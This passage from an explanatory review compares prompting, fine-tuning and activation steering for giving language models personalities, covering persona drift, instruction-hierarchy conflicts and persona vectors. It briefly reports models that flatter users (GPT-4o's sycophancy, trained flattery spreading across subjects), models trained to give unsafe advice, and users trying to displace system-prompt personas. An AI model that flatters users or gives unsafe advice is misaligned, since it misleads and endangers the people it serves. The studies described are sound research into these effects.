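Repeating the persona helped, but the students still lost about half of their visible symptoms. Applying remedies only when signs of drift appeared was no better overall than applying them on a schedule. The percentages apply only from turn 8, when the remedies began, and the scores had already dropped considerably by then. Over the whole conversation, the specific corrections reduced the loss by about 60%.

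The corrections had an unfair advantage because the model that wrote them saw the ratings for each symptom, and the same symptoms determined the final score. A correction might tell a student to fidget more, which would raise the rating without making the student more convincing. The same DeepSeek model wrote the corrections, played the friend and served as one of the four raters.

The benefits of the simpler remedies wore off quickly. Each message stayed in the context for only one reply. When the student received the full persona on a fixed schedule, its score rose by an average of 0.8 points between measurements if it had received the description, and fell by 5.2 if it had not. This suggests that placing the persona close to the newest message on every turn might help, but the researchers did not test that. Five repetitions made the students only slightly more stable than three. Keeping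 the conversation on subjects that bring out the trait may help more, at least where the developer controls both sides of the conversation.

### Conflicts with users and tasks

A user can also displace a persona immediately by asking for a different one. Developers train many models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages, and the user's messages over text from tools such as web searches. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicts between these levels. In one of four kinds of test, the higher and lower levels assigned different personas, and the model had to introduce itself.

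The researchers divided each model's score with the conflict by its score without it, so 100% means that the lower-level instruction did not reduce the score. With the higher-level instruction in English, GPT-5 averaged 96% over all four kinds of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 71%, Llama 3.1 70B 55% and Qwen3 30B 20%. Models followed personas more reliably than most other instructions. Six representative models averaged 74% on personas, compared with about 50% on tests of access control and of sticking to a task. Conflicts between the system prompt and the user were the hardest.

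Twelve of the 13 models followed the higher-level instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. Moon and colleagues suggest that the difference helps a model distinguish between them.

More recent models follow the system prompt more reliably when users push against it, but the form of the request still matters. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), GPT 5.4 followed the system prompt 99.2% of the time when users openly challenged its rules, and 97.0% when they made an ordinary-looking request that would break them. A Claude Opus model scored 95.5% and 89.2%. By analogy, a model may be less likely to drop a cheerful persona when told "Stop being so cheerful" than when asked for a formal letter of complaint.

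A persona sometimes leads a model to break an explicit instruction. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes a user who asked for a search pattern and banned commas from the reply. Without a persona, the model gave only the pattern. In the role of an analyst, it added an explanation that contained commas. On a larger scale, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models generally followed format instructions less accurately with a persona than without one, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

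Two parts of the same prompt can also conflict, for example when a profile combines traits that few people have together. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models pairs of opposed roles with equal authority, such as introvert and extravert or buyer and seller. The models acknowledged that the roles were incompatible in 72% of cases when asked directly, but in only 22% of their answers to ordinary tasks. In 45% of those answers they followed one role and dropped the other, and many of the apparent compromises also favored one role.

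The models more often addressed each role in turn when the prompt presented the conflicting roles separately, and more often took a side when it merged their traits into one description. Personality prompts usually merge traits in this way, so a developer who wants a character to be reserved with strangers and lively with friends should state when each trait applies. Otherwise, the model may follow only one without indicating it.

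## Prompting compared with fine-tuning and activation steering

A prompted personality can fade in a long conversation and may hardly affect a model's choices, so developers have looked for stronger methods. Fine-tuning builds a personality, or a better response to personality prompts, into the model's weights. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the numbers the network computes as it generates text. Both methods have outperformed prompts in some tests, but often by small margins and seldom against the best available prompt.

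### Advantages of prompting

Prompting works on models whose weights are secret, and it needs no training data or training run. It also lets one model play many characters, and it can be turned on or off immediately. Cheaper training methods have weakened some of these advantages.

Access to the model is still the biggest difference. Steering requires software that can change a model's internal activations, which companies do not normally offer for their closed models. Some companies fine-tune closed models for customers, but they choose which models and training methods to offer. In the comparisons below, researchers fine-tuned or steered only open models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters.

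The need for a training run matters less than it did, mainly because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* is 4,096 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as *W*. For *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained such adapters for a 70-billion-parameter model in about 24 hours on four graphics processors. Cho and colleagues needed only one processor for FATE-5, which controls smaller models.

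One trained model can also express many personalities. The training examples in *BIG5-CHAT* include an instruction that names a trait and its level, and FATE-5 accepts any set of five trait scores.

Prompts are still easier to correct when something goes wrong. In July 2025 xAI removed the instructions it blamed for Grok's extremist posts, without retraining the model. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) describes two problems that came from training. OpenAI made GPT-4o excessively flattering when it adjusted the model's training on human feedback, and then had to fix it. When OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users found the new model duller, and the company brought GPT-4o back. Public assistants combine a character from training with instructions in a system prompt, and developers can change only the instructions within minutes.

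Long prompts have a running cost, because the model has to process them for every reply. Comparing computation instead of prices gives a rough idea of when training pays off. Li, Liu and colleagues trained on 90,000 dialogues and kept another 10,000 for checking. Suppose that each dialogue has 150 tokens, including the instruction, and that training takes three times as much computation per token as reading a prompt. If a portrait adds 100 tokens to every request, the training run uses as much computation as adding the portrait to

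$$\frac{3 \times 90{,}000 \times 150}{100} = 405{,}000$$

replies. For a character sheet of 2,000 tokens, the figure is only about 20,000. Many services store the processed form of a repeated prompt, which makes prompting cheaper than this. Producing the training data and testing the new model add to the cost of training. A popular chatbot may still save money by training, but a small research project rarely will.

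### Training on 100,000 dialogues

Besides the problem of circular tests, Li, Liu and colleagues object that prompts such as "You are the life of the party" make little sense for a program because it does not attend parties. They wanted training data based on how people with different personalities write.

They began with 846,304 Facebook posts and their authors' Big Five scores. For each trait, they labelled the top third of the scores "high" and the bottom third "low". They then fine-tuned five "expert" copies of Llama 3 8B, one for each trait, to complete a post given its first five words and the level of the trait.

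The experts then influenced a larger model, Llama 3 70B, as it wrote replies in 10,000 everyday social situations. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The researchers added half of the expert's logits to those of the large model:

$$z_{\text{combined}} = z_{\text{70B}} + 0.5\, z_{\text{expert}}$$

Words to which the expert assigned a high probability for, say, a very anxious person therefore became more likely in the reply. Each situation received ten replies, one for the high and one for the low end of each trait, for a total of 100,000 short dialogues. The data are less human than the method might suggest, because GPT-3.5 wrote the situations and the Facebook posts influence the replies only through the experts.

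The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and 70B in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the example replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer a reply with the requested level of the trait to one with the opposite level. The table shows the average trait scores when the target was high and when it was low.

| Model and questionnaire | One-line prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
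|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Big Five Inventory | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO-120 | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| 70B, Big Five Inventory | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO-120 | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting, but the differences are small. On the 70B model, training's only advantage is 0.2 or 0.3 points when the target is low. On the 8B model, all three methods had the same gap of 2.4 points between high and low targets on the IPIP-NEO-120. DPO barely changed neuroticism on that model, with scores of 3.8 when the target was high and 3.7 when it was low, compared with 4.2 and 2.6 for prompting.

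The prompt was also weak. It was just a naive prompt with a level added, "You are a person with" a given level of a trait. The researchers did not try keywords or portraits. They gave the trained models a nearly identical sentence in the tests, so the experiment compares a short prompt with the same kind of prompt plus training. With the one-line prompt, GPT-4o mini, which had no personality training, scored 5.0 and 1.3 on the Big Five Inventory, as good as the best trained model.

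Prompting with examples of a trait worked less well than naming it. The researchers showed the 70B model ten replies from the dataset and told it that "people like you" had written them. The prompt didn't name the trait, so the model had to infer it. The 70B model scored 4.1 and 2.2 on the Big Five Inventory, and the 8B model could no longer answer the questionnaire properly.

### Realism and side effects

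*BIG5-CHAT* makes a better case for training when it looks beyond average scores. The researchers compared the correlations between the traits with those of about 619,000 people. Their measure was the distance between the two tables of correlations:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(r_{ij}-h_{ij})^2}$$

where *r* is a correlation in the model and *h* the matching one in people. The distance was 2.10 for prompting, 1.55 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.06 for DPO. A table for five traits has 20 entries that can differ, so dividing by √20 gives the typical error in a single correlation. It is 0.47 for prompting, 0.35 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.46 for DPO. Supervised fine-tuning was more realistic, but its correlations were still far from the human ones. DPO was hardly better than the prompt.

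Two graduate students also compared 200 replies from the dataset with replies that Llama 3 70B wrote from a one-line prompt. They judged that the dataset's reply expressed the trait better in 50% of cases and worse in 10%, with similar results for realism. The students rated only the training data, not the models trained on it. An automatic classifier rated those models in new situations, where only DPO was better than prompting. The classifier was trained on the same Facebook posts as the experts, so it may have favoured their style.

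The strongest argument for supervised fine-tuning is that it damaged the 70B model's other abilities less than prompting or DPO did. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 74.5% without a personality. Its average over the ten personalities was about 62% with prompts, 72% with supervised fine-tuning and 52% with DPO. The differences were larger in school mathematics, where a prompt for high neuroticism cut the score from 80.6% to 26.0%. For the same trait, the score was 76.0% with supervised fine-tuning and 15.2% with DPO.

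The paper also reports that supervised fine-tuning raised the model's average score across all the tests from 54.5% to about 60%. This improvement is doubtful. It depends heavily on a five-option test of common sense. The original model scored 27% on that test, close to the 20% expected from guessing, while the fine-tuned versions averaged about 76%. A model of this size is unlikely to lack common sense to that degree, so the original probably answered in an unsuitable format, which the training corrected.

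### Traits that spread beyond the training data

Deleting a prompt ends its effect, whereas training can change a model's behaviour even on subjects that the training data never covered. To measure this spread, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, 2026) trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who asked legal or medical questions. They then counted how often the same behaviour appeared on other subjects, such as cooking and finance.

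The two rates followed an approximate rule:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here *p* is the share of replies that show the behaviour, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose *α* is −0.5 and *β* is 0.8. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would then do so for about 31% of questions on the new subject. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the rate on the new subject would rise to 70%. With a *β* of 0.4, it would rise only to about 50%.

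For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models fairly well. When the researchers predicted the results of a model left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in flattery.

On Qwen2.5 14B, LoRA and weight decay, a technique that discourages large weights, did not prevent the spread and changed *β* by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers worked better for unsafe advice, lowering *β* by a median of 0.28. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and the model flattered about as often on new subjects as on the trained ones.

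Developers want some spread, since a cheerful assistant should be cheerful about both recipes and tax forms. But the training data may also teach something besides the intended trait. In one low-agreeableness reply from *BIG5-CHAT*, the speaker tells a helpful friend to "save it". A model trained on many such replies might become less polite and also less willing to help users. Mukherjee and colleagues' figures are for unsafe advice and flattery, which are not Big Five traits, so they can't be used to predict how far disagreeableness would spread.

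### How activation steering works

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, the activations. A persona vector is a direction in this space that corresponds to a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how it works:

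1. Write one set of prompts that bring out a trait, such as malice, and another set that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions with both sets. Another model then removes answers that are incoherent or do not show the intended behaviour.
3. Average the activations at one layer for each group of answers, and subtract one average from the other.

In symbols, the persona vector is

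$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

where *h̄*⁺ is the average with the trait and *h̄*⁻ the average without it. To strengthen the trait, researchers add the vector to the activations *h* while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The constant *μ* is the typical length of the activations at that layer, so *c* = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical activation. A negative *c* weakens the trait. The same vector can also measure a trait without changing the activations, because *h* · *v* / ‖*v*‖ is how far they already point in its direction.

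Persona vectors depend on prompting because extracting them requires at least some prompted answers that show the trait. Researchers can also use the vectors to see when a model acquires its characters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for malice, flattery, rudeness and humour at 17 stages in the pre-training of OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, although humour developed much later than malice. Vectors from early stages could still steer the finished chat model. This supports Lu and colleagues' view that the range of characters comes from pre-training.

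The experiment also suggests that different stages of later training make different unpleasant characters harder to produce. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the rudeness vector. The effects of the malice and flattery vectors did not weaken until the next stage, when the developers trained the model with DPO.

### What steering reveals about prompts

A prompt can affect a reply only through the model's activations, so its effect can also be written as a vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, calculated this vector for every token of a reply. They had a model write a reply with a personality prompt, then ran the same reply through the model without the prompt and subtracted the activations:

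$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with prompt}} - h_i^{\text{without prompt}}$$

The prompt's effect was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others. Standard steering adds the same vector to every token, so it also alters tokens that a prompt would leave almost unchanged. That may be one reason strong steering often makes text incoherent.

Heyman and Vandeputte then built a form of steering that adjusts its strength to each token:

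$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha \,\max(0,\; w\cdot h_i + b)\; z$$

The vector *z* is the steering direction, *α* sets the overall strength, and *w* and *b* determine how much steering each token receives. The researchers trained these values to reproduce the activations of replies in which a prompt had succeeded. The next table shows how strongly three models expressed malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up, as rated by another model from 0 to 100. The researchers set the steering strength so that steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones.

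| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Standard persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Adjusted to each token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Same strength for every token, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Adjusted to each token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

At equal coherence, standard persona vectors were much weaker than prompts. Adjusting the steering strength for each token helped a great deal when steering a single layer but little when steering all layers, probably because the network can shift the effect to the right tokens in later layers. The all-layer methods in the table also learned from successful prompts, so their results show how much a steering method can learn from a good prompt.

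For flattery in Llama 3.2 3B, the adjusted steering in all layers reproduced the prompt's effect from the tenth layer onward better than a second prompt with the same meaning did. A prompt for a simple trait may therefore act mostly along one direction in each layer. But prompts can also do things that a single direction cannot. On formatting instructions, Gemma 2 9B complied 85.7% of the time with prompts and at most 71.9% with steering alone. The researchers did not test a Big Five portrait, which describes several habits at once and may need more than one direction.

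### Broad traits and specific words

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts and steering at three levels of detail. In one personality example, the broadest target is to express autonomy, the middle one is to express it through self-directed choices, and the most specific is to use the word "self-authored".

GPT-4.1 mini gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 4, for how well it expressed the target, followed the user's request and read fluently. The researchers combined them with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one rating is low. Ratings of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2.

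Across all subjects tested, which included sentiment and style as well as personality, prompting scored around 3.0 at every level of specificity on Gemma 2 9B. The best steering method's score fell from 2.94 on the broadest targets to 1.72 on the most specific. The following table shows scores for the personality targets only, averaged over Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The "difference of averages" is the same kind of vector as a persona vector, and the "trained vector" comes from a separate training procedure.

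| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Specific word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Zero-shot prompt | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.28 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.17 | 3.43 | 3.49 |
| Difference of averages | 2.82 | 3.05 | 0.07 |
| Trained vector | 2.90 | 3.31 | 1.23 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting outperforms steering overall. For personality, however, zero-shot prompts did better than steering only at the level of specific words, which hardly count as personality. At the two broader levels, both steering methods did slightly better than a zero-shot prompt. The prompt with three examples was the best method at every level, whereas examples worked poorly in *BIG5-CHAT*. This is probably because Xu and colleagues added their examples to a description of the target instead of leaving the model to infer it.

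Steering also had an advantage because the researchers searched for its best strength on separate validation questions but did not search for a better zero-shot prompt.

### Steering against P²

Blas and colleagues tested steering directly against P². Two earlier studies with similar steering methods had reached opposite conclusions about which was better. Blas and colleagues suspected that some researchers had tried too narrow a range of strengths, since the right setting can differ enormously between layers. They therefore measured strength in units based on the distance between the average activations for a trait and for its opposite, and kept increasing it until the text stopped being fluent.

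On open-ended questions about everyday situations, steering made 11 of 14 models express the Big Five traits more strongly than P² did, by 3.6 to 16.4%. Combining the two worked best in 13 of the 14, with gains of 5.6 to 21.9% over P² alone. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

The scoring probably favoured steering. Blas and colleagues calculated the steering vectors from 1,000 short statements for each trait, half expressing the trait and half its opposite. They then used the same statements to train the classifier that scored the replies, so a steered model may have scored highly partly because it wrote like those statements. They also reported each steering method at its best strength, whereas P² has no strength setting to optimise. Human ratings of the same replies would show whether steering's advantage is real.

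The success of the combination seems to conflict with a result from Frising and Balcells. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find the directions in the model's activations that best predicted the characters' scores. These directions also separated adjectives from opposite ends of each trait, so they could detect personality beyond the questionnaire.

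To test steering, the researchers gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and had it choose the five that suited it best. Changing the strength of the extraversion vector moved the choices across the full range from introverted to extraverted. When they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, the vector had no visible effect. The model chose extraverted statements at every strength, even when the vector pushed toward introversion.

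In Blas and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the prompt and the vector had the same goal, so the two results are compatible. Frising and Balcells also used a weaker intervention, adding the vector only at the last token of the input, while Blas and colleagues added it throughout the reply. The model can draw on a description in the prompt for every token it writes. Frising and Balcells' experiment therefore does not show that prompts override all forms of steering.

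The vectors also had little visible effect on open-ended answers. Frising and Balcells suggest that some tasks, such as customer service, impose a style of response that neither prompts nor vectors can easily change. They based this hypothesis on reading sample outputs and did not measure it.

### Training a model to follow trait scores

Training's advantage over prompting is clearest when a developer wants a particular level of a trait, such as 70 out of 100. Cho and colleagues designed FATE-5 for this purpose. It puts a "soft prompt" of 64 vectors before the user's text. These vectors take the place of word vectors but do not correspond to any words. A small network calculates them from the five target scores.

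The network learned from about 46,000 examples. Roughly 30,000 came from *BIG5-CHAT*, and the rest were Reddit comments by people with known Big Five scores. The researchers also trained it on two questionnaires, using the target scores to work out the correct answers. A target of 75 out of 100 corresponds to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the correct answer is 4 for a positively keyed item and 2 for a negatively keyed one.

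This first stage made the dialogues less natural, so Cho and colleagues added a second one. The model wrote five versions of a reply, and another model rated how natural each one was and estimated the speaker's traits. The reward for a reply was

$$\text{reward} = \text{naturalness} - \text{error in the estimated traits}$$

with both terms on a scale of 100. A LoRA adapter then learned by DPO to prefer the best version to the worst.

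On two questionnaires not used in training, FATE-5 had a typical error of 8.9 to 12.4 points, depending on the model, compared with 18.0 to 25.4 points for Big5-Scaler's prompts. Always answering 50 would give an error of 28.9 points, and steering was hardly better than that. However, FATE-5 was the only method trained on questionnaires, and different Big Five tests contain many similar items, so dialogue is a fairer test.

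In the test where judges picked the agent with more of a trait, people also rated how natural Llama 3 8B's dialogues were.

| Method | Correct choices | Naturalness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Big5-Scaler prompt | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Steering | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

Steering made the traits recognisable but ruined the conversation. FATE-5 avoided most of this damage, though the prompted dialogues were still the most natural. FATE-5's 5.4-point lead over the prompt in correct choices is weak evidence, because its standard error is at least 4 points if the 984 ratings were spread evenly over the study's five methods. The ratings by three language models are more convincing, because FATE-5 scored 11 to 21 points higher than the prompt on all three models tested.

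A better prompt might have reduced that lead. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, Cho and colleagues removed parts of FATE-5 to see what each contributed. When they kept only a plain text prompt containing the five scores, the language models chose correctly 69.0% of the time, compared with 63.7% for Big5-Scaler and 75.3% for FATE-5. The plain prompt thus closed nearly half of the gap between the two methods, and its dialogues were rated more natural than FATE-5's. When the researchers kept the training but removed the questionnaires, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about the same as guessing.
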